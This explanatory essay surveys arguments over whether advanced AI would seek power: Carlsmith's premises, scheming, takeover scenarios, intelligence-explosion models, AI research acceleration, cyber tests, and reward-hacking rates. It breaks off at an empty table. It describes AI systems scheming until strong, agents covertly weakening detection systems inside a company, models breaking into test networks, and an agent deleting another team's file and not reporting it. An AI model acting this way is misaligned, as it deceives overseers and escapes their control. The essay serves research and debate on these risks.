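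An unintended goal might even be easier to learn than the intended one. "Find the green arrow" is simpler than "find the exit", and a goal that gives quick feedback is easier to train on than one that is rewarded only after hundreds of steps. A highly capable system would probably understand what its developers had wanted, just as an embezzler understands what the employer wanted, but the difficulty is getting the system to care.

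Most unintended goals would not lead to a takeover. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. This could do serious harm, but the system is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to disconnect it.

### Why a system might behave well until it is strong

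Suppose a system has a long-term goal that its developers did not intend, and it understands its situation. If it tries to seize power while it is weak, the developers will retrain or delete it. If it behaves well, they will release it and give it more responsibility. Its best plan is therefore to act exactly as an aligned system would until it has a good chance of seizing power, a strategy researchers call scheming.

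Carlsmith points out that such a system might continue to behave well long after its release. It might seek control only when something improved its chances of success, such as widespread disruption caused by other misaligned systems. Years of good behavior would then be weak evidence that it was safe.

But scheming requires a lot to be true at once. The system's goal must extend beyond its current task, release must help it achieve that goal, and its deception must fool people who are looking for it. A system with only short-term goals would have much less to gain from waiting. Carlsmith is unsure how common scheming would be. Developers can search for situations that bring out hidden goals, and they may learn to identify a system's goals from its internal workings.

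### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith combined these ideas into an argument about what could happen by 2070. It concerns AI agents that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people who have predicted events unusually accurately, about the same premises. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The last column below shows how his overall estimate changes if we replace one of his figures with theirs and keep the other five.

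| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's total with their figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Some agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
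| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

Carlsmith's figures give:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is a probability of about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Doubling either of the two 40 percent figures would produce that increase. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

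The superforecasters put the overall risk at 1 percent, although multiplying their median answers gives only 0.2 percent. They were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build dangerous agents, but far less worried about what would follow. The premise about disempowerment makes the most difference. Carlsmith himself sees a large gap between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of human control over the world. People would have strong reasons to respond to smaller disasters before losing control.

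He lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far their record on short-term questions applied to long-term ones. He also regards the last premise as largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill may not help much.

AI progress since 2021 makes Carlsmith's first premise look much more likely than 65 percent, now that agents can solve famous open problems in mathematics. Raising that probability to 100 percent would increase his total only to 7.9 percent, because most of the uncertainty is in the later premises.

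Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can make the final estimate too low. People may struggle to imagine that all the earlier premises are true, and so set the later probabilities too low. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to shrink the final number. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such agents out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

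### Do drives to dominate come from evolution?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people who fear power-seeking AI are projecting human traits onto machines. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and status, and the successful ones left more descendants, but AI systems have no such history. Pinker writes that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and cites women as an example of advanced intelligence without that defect. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* adds that people set the goals of a properly designed AI system from outside, and can make them conditional.

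This is a good objection to the idea that machines would be ambitious because people are. It does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires no evolved desire for power. Drivers want petrol because they need it to travel, even though they did not evolve a desire for it. Carlsmith adds that much human restraint depends on circumstances. Most people will not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. People also live among others of roughly equal ability who can punish them, and a superintelligent system might have no such equals.

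A better version of the objection is that AI developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train against power-seeking by penalising it whenever they see it. Carlsmith accepts that this might work even on a system with other faults. He compares it to the way most people rarely consider murder as a solution to their problems. But murder seldom helps people get what they want, so they give up little by ruling it out. A system that could achieve its goal by gaining power would have to keep ignoring an option it knew would work.

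### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent agent's desires might be effectively random, then uses decision theory to work out what such an agent would be likely to do. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to survive, improve itself, develop new technology or acquire resources.

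Power could be useful to a superintelligent agent without being rational for it to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if a superintelligent agent wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up resources first would delay the delivery. Gallow also argues that anyone who says power would cost such an agent little is already assuming something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent does not want.

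Gallow's results partly agree with the theorems of Turner and colleagues, since both show a tendency to keep options open. But he denies that this amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense, because a larger set of options might consist of many trivial choices. The tendencies he identifies can also conflict. For example, a risky plan to gain resources might give an agent more choices later but leave more to chance. In a reply to critics, Gallow says he does not know which tendency would be stronger.

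Critics argue that control over the world would serve the great majority of random goals if an agent could get it early and use it for a long time. This is plausible for an agent that wants as much of something as possible, such as paperclips, but less so for one that wants a quart of milk. Gallow asks those who disagree which distribution of desires they would use instead. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but concludes that it may not predict much, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they offer. An agent choosing between money and political allies, for example, might gain more power from either, depending on its goals. The ranking is easier if one option is control over nearly everything.

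An agent might also want some power, but not enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but do not try to wipe out every rival, perhaps because states care at least a little about people elsewhere.

### Does counting possible goals tell us anything?

*Counting arguments in AI safety* defines a counting argument as reasoning that when one kind of possibility greatly outnumbers another, we should expect the more numerous kind unless we have a strong reason not to. Applied to AI, the argument is that countless goals would lead a system to behave well in training for selfish reasons, while only a few would lead it to do so sincerely, so scheming is more likely.

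The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that training does not produce goals at random. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks (the type of program behind modern AI) almost never work. A network that has learned to recognise cats in a set of photographs could respond to new photographs in countless ways, nearly all of them wrong. Yet trained networks usually get new photographs right, because training favours some solutions over others. The number of possible goals is therefore no evidence of which one a system will have unless we know what training favours.

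One reply is that researchers spent years learning to make networks work on new examples, so their success does not show that the problem was never real. Nobody has had comparable practice at removing hidden goals from superintelligent systems. This reply makes the comparison somewhat less reassuring, but it gives no positive reason to expect scheming. Carlsmith's points about simple goals and quick feedback are more useful because they concern what training favours. He also considers the opposite possibility, that the systems that perform best in training may be the ones that sincerely care about doing what their developers want.

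### The effect of training agents on long tasks

The most important reply to all these objections is based on commercial demand and how AI systems are trained, rather than on evolution, random desires or counting. Companies want AI agents that can run a factory or manage a scientific project over many months. Carlsmith expects competition to push developers to automate more and more of this long-term work. He also expects that training systems on tasks with many steps would tend to give them long-term goals.

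Suppose developers reward an agent for completing a month-long engineering project. Along the way, a server fails, a supplier cancels and the agent runs out of compute. An agent that gives up gets no reward, while one that makes backups, finds another supplier and obtains more compute does. Over thousands of projects, training would strengthen the agent's habits of protecting its work, gathering resources and getting around obstacles. These habits would develop even if nobody chose the agent's goals at random or gave it a survival instinct. The agent might also learn to treat a human decision to stop the project as an obstacle to get around.

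Power-seeking is more plausible for an agent that works on long projects than for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. But developers can also reward the agent for stopping when told to, and customers would want an agent that stops when, for example, they cancel an order. Developers could also divide a long project among specialised systems that each see only a small part of it, although Carlsmith notes that a well-coordinated group of such systems might act like a single agent with broad abilities.

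### What each side must still show

Those who expect a superintelligent system to seek control have to explain why the goals it learned in training would extend beyond its assigned work, and why gaining power over people would be worth the effort and risk. Saying that power is useful is not enough. They also need to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no theory that data could refute. One testable prediction is that agents trained on longer tasks will resist interruption more often, even when developers train them not to. The argument would be much weaker if resistance disappeared as training improved, even in unfamiliar situations.

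Sceptics have to show that restraint an AI system learned under supervision would last once people could no longer stop it. Tests on weaker systems can provide some evidence, but nobody can safely give a superintelligent system a real opportunity to take over and see whether it does. Good behaviour in tests would be more convincing if researchers could also read a system's goals from its internal workings and confirm that it was not waiting for such an opportunity.

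## How might a superintelligent AI take control, and what could stop it?

An AI system that wanted power would begin as software on someone else's computers, in a world where people own the money, the weapons and the power stations. Most accounts of how it could overcome that disadvantage start with AI speeding up AI research, until one system or group of systems is far more capable than its overseers. The accounts differ on how fast this would happen and how much power people would hand over voluntarily.

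### Four accounts of a takeover

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides a takeover into phases. At first, human researchers do most of the work of improving an AI system. Then the system becomes better at AI design than they are, and each improvement helps it make the next. Once it is capable enough, it makes plans and gathers resources in secret while appearing to cooperate. It acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. A system that excels at AI research can use that skill to acquire others, such as strategy and persuasion, so it doesn't need them from the start.

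*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each generation of its AI to build the next. China steals a model called Agent-2, and the race between China and the United States brings OpenBrain more government support. By the time of Agent-4, *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain as a corporation of AIs with a shrinking number of human managers. Agent-4 appears obedient but has its own aims.

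The story splits when OpenBrain's staff find evidence of this. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut Agent-4 down and build systems they can understand better, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power. In the "race" ending, they carry on because they fear losing their lead. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the government relies on that successor for economic and military advice. Once the AI systems have enough robots to manage without people, they kill almost everyone.

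Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI system, Sable, escapes its developer's control before it is superintelligent. It acquires money and human helpers, then causes a pandemic. The survivors need AI to find treatments and replace lost workers, so they build the data centres, factories and robots that Sable needs. It becomes superintelligent only later, and then no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present this as a forecast. They compare it to a chess game in which a beginner can be sure of losing to a program but can't predict its moves.

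The comparison with chess explains why doubts about one particular takeover story do not refute the general argument. But chess players start with equal forces. Even the best program can lose to an amateur if it starts with too few pieces, and an AI system would start with hardly any. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the system's advantage in ability would be large enough to make up for that start.

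In August 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, described a route to takeover that relies less on a sudden leap in ability. A group of AI agents first sets up a hidden operation inside an AI company. It recruits newer, more capable models and weakens the systems meant to detect it. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group eventually gains control of the company and the development of future models. If governments and armed forces have come to depend on those models by then, the group may be able to seize hard power too. Cotra expected AI agents to be capable of setting up such a hidden operation within about six months, but this was not a forecast of a takeover by then.

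| Account | Where the takeover starts | Main source of power | Best chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One system that improves itself | Superior planning and technology | Before it finishes preparing in secret |
| *AI 2027* | A company racing against China | Authority that the company and government give it | When staff find evidence of hidden aims |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One system that escapes its developer | People's dependence on it in a crisis | Before anyone builds such a system |
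| Cotra | A group of agents inside an AI company | Influence over every later model | While people can still check the company's systems independently |

In Cotra's account and *AI 2027*, the company gives its AI systems most of their opportunities to take control. This makes those accounts easier to believe, because AI companies already have a commercial reason to automate their own work. It also gives people more chances to intervene than they have in Bostrom's account.

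### How a small lead could become a decisive one

An intelligence explosion could lead to a takeover by creating what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals. A head start matters more when ability is growing faster. Suppose one company is four weeks ahead of its closest rival. Its system is about 5 percent more capable if AI ability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every week.

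The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons not to use them for conquest. Bostrom argues that an AI system might have fewer such reasons. But the example also shows that a lead in one technology doesn't automatically bring control over everything else. A system with better software would still need to influence or replace whoever runs the factories, the power grid and the armed forces.

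### A simple model of the intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Economists summarise that contest in a number, r. It is the number of times software doubles in ability when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles:

software ability = (total research effort so far)^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, and that systems with twice the ability do research twice as fast. At r = 2, total effort must grow by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2, for ability to double. Each doubling therefore needs 1.41 times as much new effort as the one before. But the researchers are now twice as fast, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 71 percent, as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort as the last and takes about 35 percent longer. The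 general rule is:

length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings amount to roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
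| 1 | 100% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | 39 months | 53 years |

Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1; below that, it continues but slows down, even with AI doing all the research. At r = 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years, which is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached its limits. An explosion could still be large enough to matter before then.

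Nobody knows r for today's AI research. In a 2025 Forethought study, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used 1.2 as their central estimate and considered values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Values in that range could lead to either a runaway explosion or a rapid slowdown, so we can't tell from the theory alone which to expect.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By that measure, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95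 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The result surprised some close observers. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

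The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about work such as choosing a research direction.

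Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is causing it, either. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because people had invented reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes the company as crediting human research for the gains it could identify. METR accepts that other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI has since become the main cause.

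Outsiders cannot properly check that claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves more weight than a company's own announcement, because METR could see the data, but less than a result other researchers could reproduce.

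### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if AI contributes substantially to doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier pace, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that doubling the pace of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it.

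Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from its models at the time was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

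On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model did not meet the threshold by itself. Acting on expectations is reasonable because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The statement is important evidence that the company believes its forecast, but much weaker evidence that the forecast is right.

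### What a doubled pace implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Companies make progress by training models on more compute as well as by improving algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double.

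Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, so labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, but she considers the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

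Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. That would require the acceleration to keep growing, and a doubled pace does not show that it will. Even with r below 1, progress would jump when companies first brought in millions of AI researchers, then slow as ideas became harder to find. If AI progress at Anthropic is three or four times its old pace by late 2027, an intelligence explosion will look much more likely. If it is still double, or has fallen back, AI will have greatly sped up research without setting off a runaway process.

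The *AI 2027* team has already changed its forecasts in response to METR's findings. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The team's August review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The team also acknowledged wrong predictions, such as that China would have merged its AI projects by then.

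In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The August figure combines many indicators, while the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up research, which in August lagged well behind most of the other indicators. The change between the two figures therefore depends heavily on METR's estimate, which relies on evidence the public cannot see.

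### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a claim as dramatic as the prediction of an intelligence explosion needs unusually strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth can also stall because one essential step is hard to improve, or because energy and materials run short. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

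The model above already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since each doubling needs more effort than the last at every value of r in the table. The outcome depends on whether effort grows fast enough to compensate. In Thorstad's chip example, research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times, which implies an r of roughly 5. Chip progress did not explode, because denser chips did not design their successors by themselves. Research effort therefore grew only as fast as companies hired people, a limit that automated research would remove.

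Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. Doubling some measure of software may not double a system's ability to do research. If a thousandfold improvement in efficiency made an AI system only a few times better at finding new ideas, the loop in the model would weaken with each cycle. Estimates of r from past software progress do not fully settle this, because people did most of the research behind that progress.

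METR's assessment partly meets his demand for evidence, since it measures a speed-up that he could reasonably regard as speculative when he wrote. But it covers only one company and one year, so it cannot show that growth would continue through ten doublings. Bostrom's account needs growth close to that, but Cotra's doesn't, because agents only somewhat better than an AI company's staff might gain control of the company if the staff had stopped checking the agents' work.

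### The limits of compute and experiment time

Even if AI researchers think much faster than people, they could still have to wait for experiments. A company may have millions of them proposing ideas, but each serious test takes up chips that other tests need. If the company's compute stays fixed, and labour and compute are equally important, as Cotra assumes, doubling the AI systems' ability raises research effort by only 41 percent. At r = 2, each doubling also needs 41 percent more effort than the last, so every doubling takes the same time, and ability grows exponentially instead of explosively.

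A large gain in coding brings a smaller gain in research, because tasks that AI cannot speed up slow research too, like the steps still done by hand in the chair workshop. Anthropic's contributors now add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa infers from this only that coding agents plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive (*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*), and others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

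The *AI 2027* team has accepted part of this objection. Its August update accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, and this made very fast intelligence explosions less likely in its simulations. Halstead also allowed for obstacles the model might be missing by requiring, in a quarter of his simulations, at least six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work.

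One main reply is that AI systems could choose their experiments better and so learn more from the same chips. The August update mentions preliminary results in which an Anthropic model, Opus 5, matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The other is that AI could help design and manufacture chips, so compute would not stay fixed. Halstead thinks accounting for this would make an explosion lasting more than five years quite unlikely.

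METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the evidence Anthropic redacted. On the public evidence, an intelligence explosion within days looks implausible, because a company cannot train and test new models that quickly. One that takes many months or a few years remains possible, and could still happen faster than most legislatures can act.

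### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would consider even a very capable system unlikely to take control. In "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people became powerful through tools and institutions rather than bigger brains, and that people can use AI as another tool. They also expect AI to have little advantage over trained people with good software at forecasting and persuasion, which would both be useful in a takeover.

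Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without perfect alignment. A bank limits what each cashier can do, keeps records and requires a second signature for large payments, so it doesn't rely only on its cashiers' honesty. Companies could similarly restrict an AI system's permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. And since organisations adopt technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, a system would have to prove reliable on less important work before anyone trusted it with a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover dangerous tendencies during that time.

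AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, and competition gives them a reason to. A takeover that began inside one of them would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI, though slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run hospitals or power stations. Cotra's route would need wider adoption only later, when governments came to depend on AI.

A long trial period would also protect less against a scheming system, which would behave well in order to earn more responsibility. For the same reason, restrictions on a system's permissions help only as long as companies keep them in place. The bank comparison works because auditors can understand what cashiers do. It would be much weaker if the auditors were also AI systems that nobody could check.

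Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In September 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. That November, they published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team in *Asterisk* magazine. Both sides agreed that if companies built and deployed AI in the near future that could do everything people can, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether such AI will arrive soon and whether people would notice its effects in time to adapt.

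### Rival AI systems and defenders

A superintelligent system might have rivals. If several companies had systems of similar ability, each system could protect its own computers, look for signs of attack and warn people about the others. Defenders might also have far more compute than a system that had to hide. The gap between developers is currently modest. In its August update, the *AI 2027* team cites a benchmark comparison in which Chinese models are about four months behind the leading American ones, though the team suspects the real gap is larger.

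AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also explores this possibility, in a separate scenario where two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. A one-month lead matters little while AI ability doubles every year, but a great deal during a fast intelligence explosion. Rivals therefore offer the most protection if the need for compute and experiments keeps progress gradual, but a sudden seizure of power is less likely in that case anyway.

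Whether rival AI systems protect people also depends on their goals. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned, and they make a deal at humanity's expense. Such a deal would be difficult if neither system could rely on the other to keep it, and each might gain more by exposing its rival to people. But companies train their models in similar ways, so several could develop similar faults. Rival systems make it harder for one system to dominate everyone, but they do not guarantee that people will keep control, and competition between companies can make all of them less careful.

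Defenders inside AI companies can inspect the models and the computers they run on, an advantage governments lack. Zinner reports that Anthropic's policy includes a plan to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Such records would help against the hidden operation Cotra describes, especially if an independent group could read them with tools that the newest models had not helped to build.

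### Slowing down on purpose

Yudkowsky and Soares think no such defence would work against superintelligence, and want an international ban on building it until researchers know how to make it safe. The *AI 2027* team has proposed a delay instead. Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would postpone superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan relies on a deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each country could verify that the other was complying. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still roughly double every year in this scenario.

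A delay would help against every route in the table, since each depends on AI becoming more capable faster than people learn to check it. It would also help if r turned out to be below 1, though the lost benefits would then outweigh the gain in safety. But a country or company that expected an explosion would have the strongest reason to break the deal, because even a short lead could be decisive. Inspectors could count chips fairly easily, since large data centres are hard to hide, but improvements in algorithms are much easier to keep secret and reduce the number of chips a cheat would need.

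Companies could also slow down on their own, but they would risk losing their lead to less careful competitors. Anthropic's policy separates the measures it plans to take from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the stricter measures, according to Zinner, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

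## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

To take control of an AI company, let alone a country, an AI system would need both the ability and the inclination to do so. Researchers test the two separately, because a system might be very good at hacking but never do it unasked, or might cheat constantly but lack the skill to do much harm. Tests from late 2026 found that ability in programming and hacking was growing fast, but that judgement was weaker. They also found low rates of misbehaviour in the best models, although those models often suspect they are being tested.

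### How long a task AI can complete

METR's 27-hour time horizon for public models means that they can complete half of tasks that take skilled people 27 hours. Both this figure and the doubling time of 3.6 months come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity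 of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so models crossed that range easily. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, which makes the more recent doublings harder to dismiss.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for anyone planning a takeover. A ten-step plan with even odds at each step would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. In programming, an agent can usually notice an error and try again, but a failed attempt to seize power might alert the people who could stop the next one.

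The longest horizons also come from tasks with checkable answers, which suit the way developers train these models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

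Real jobs show a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison is a strong argument against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI system can take over, but a weaker one against METR's own measurements, because it uses extrapolations from a different index.

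A takeover would involve a lot of work without checkable answers, such as judging whom to trust and how long a deception will last. On this evidence, current systems are poorly equipped for most of that work. METR (2026) also thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research. But an AI system would rely mainly on programming and hacking to gain a hidden foothold inside its developer's computers, and AI has advanced most in those skills.

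### Breaking into a protected network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier networks, it contained no weak path for models to find.

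AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy test network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer.

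AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

The test left out several obstacles that an attacker would normally face. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not mean a member of the public could point the released model at a real company and break in.

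Some of these conditions matter more than others for a takeover. Safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model offer little reassurance about what happens inside an AI company, because developers often test their models without them. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit. AISI's test did not measure whether a model could stay hidden for months in a company whose staff and monitoring software are looking for intruders, which is much harder than getting into an unwatched network in 15 hours.

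### How often AI agents cheat

Evidence about inclination comes mostly from tests of "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan gives agents 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

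Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows enormous differences between models:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
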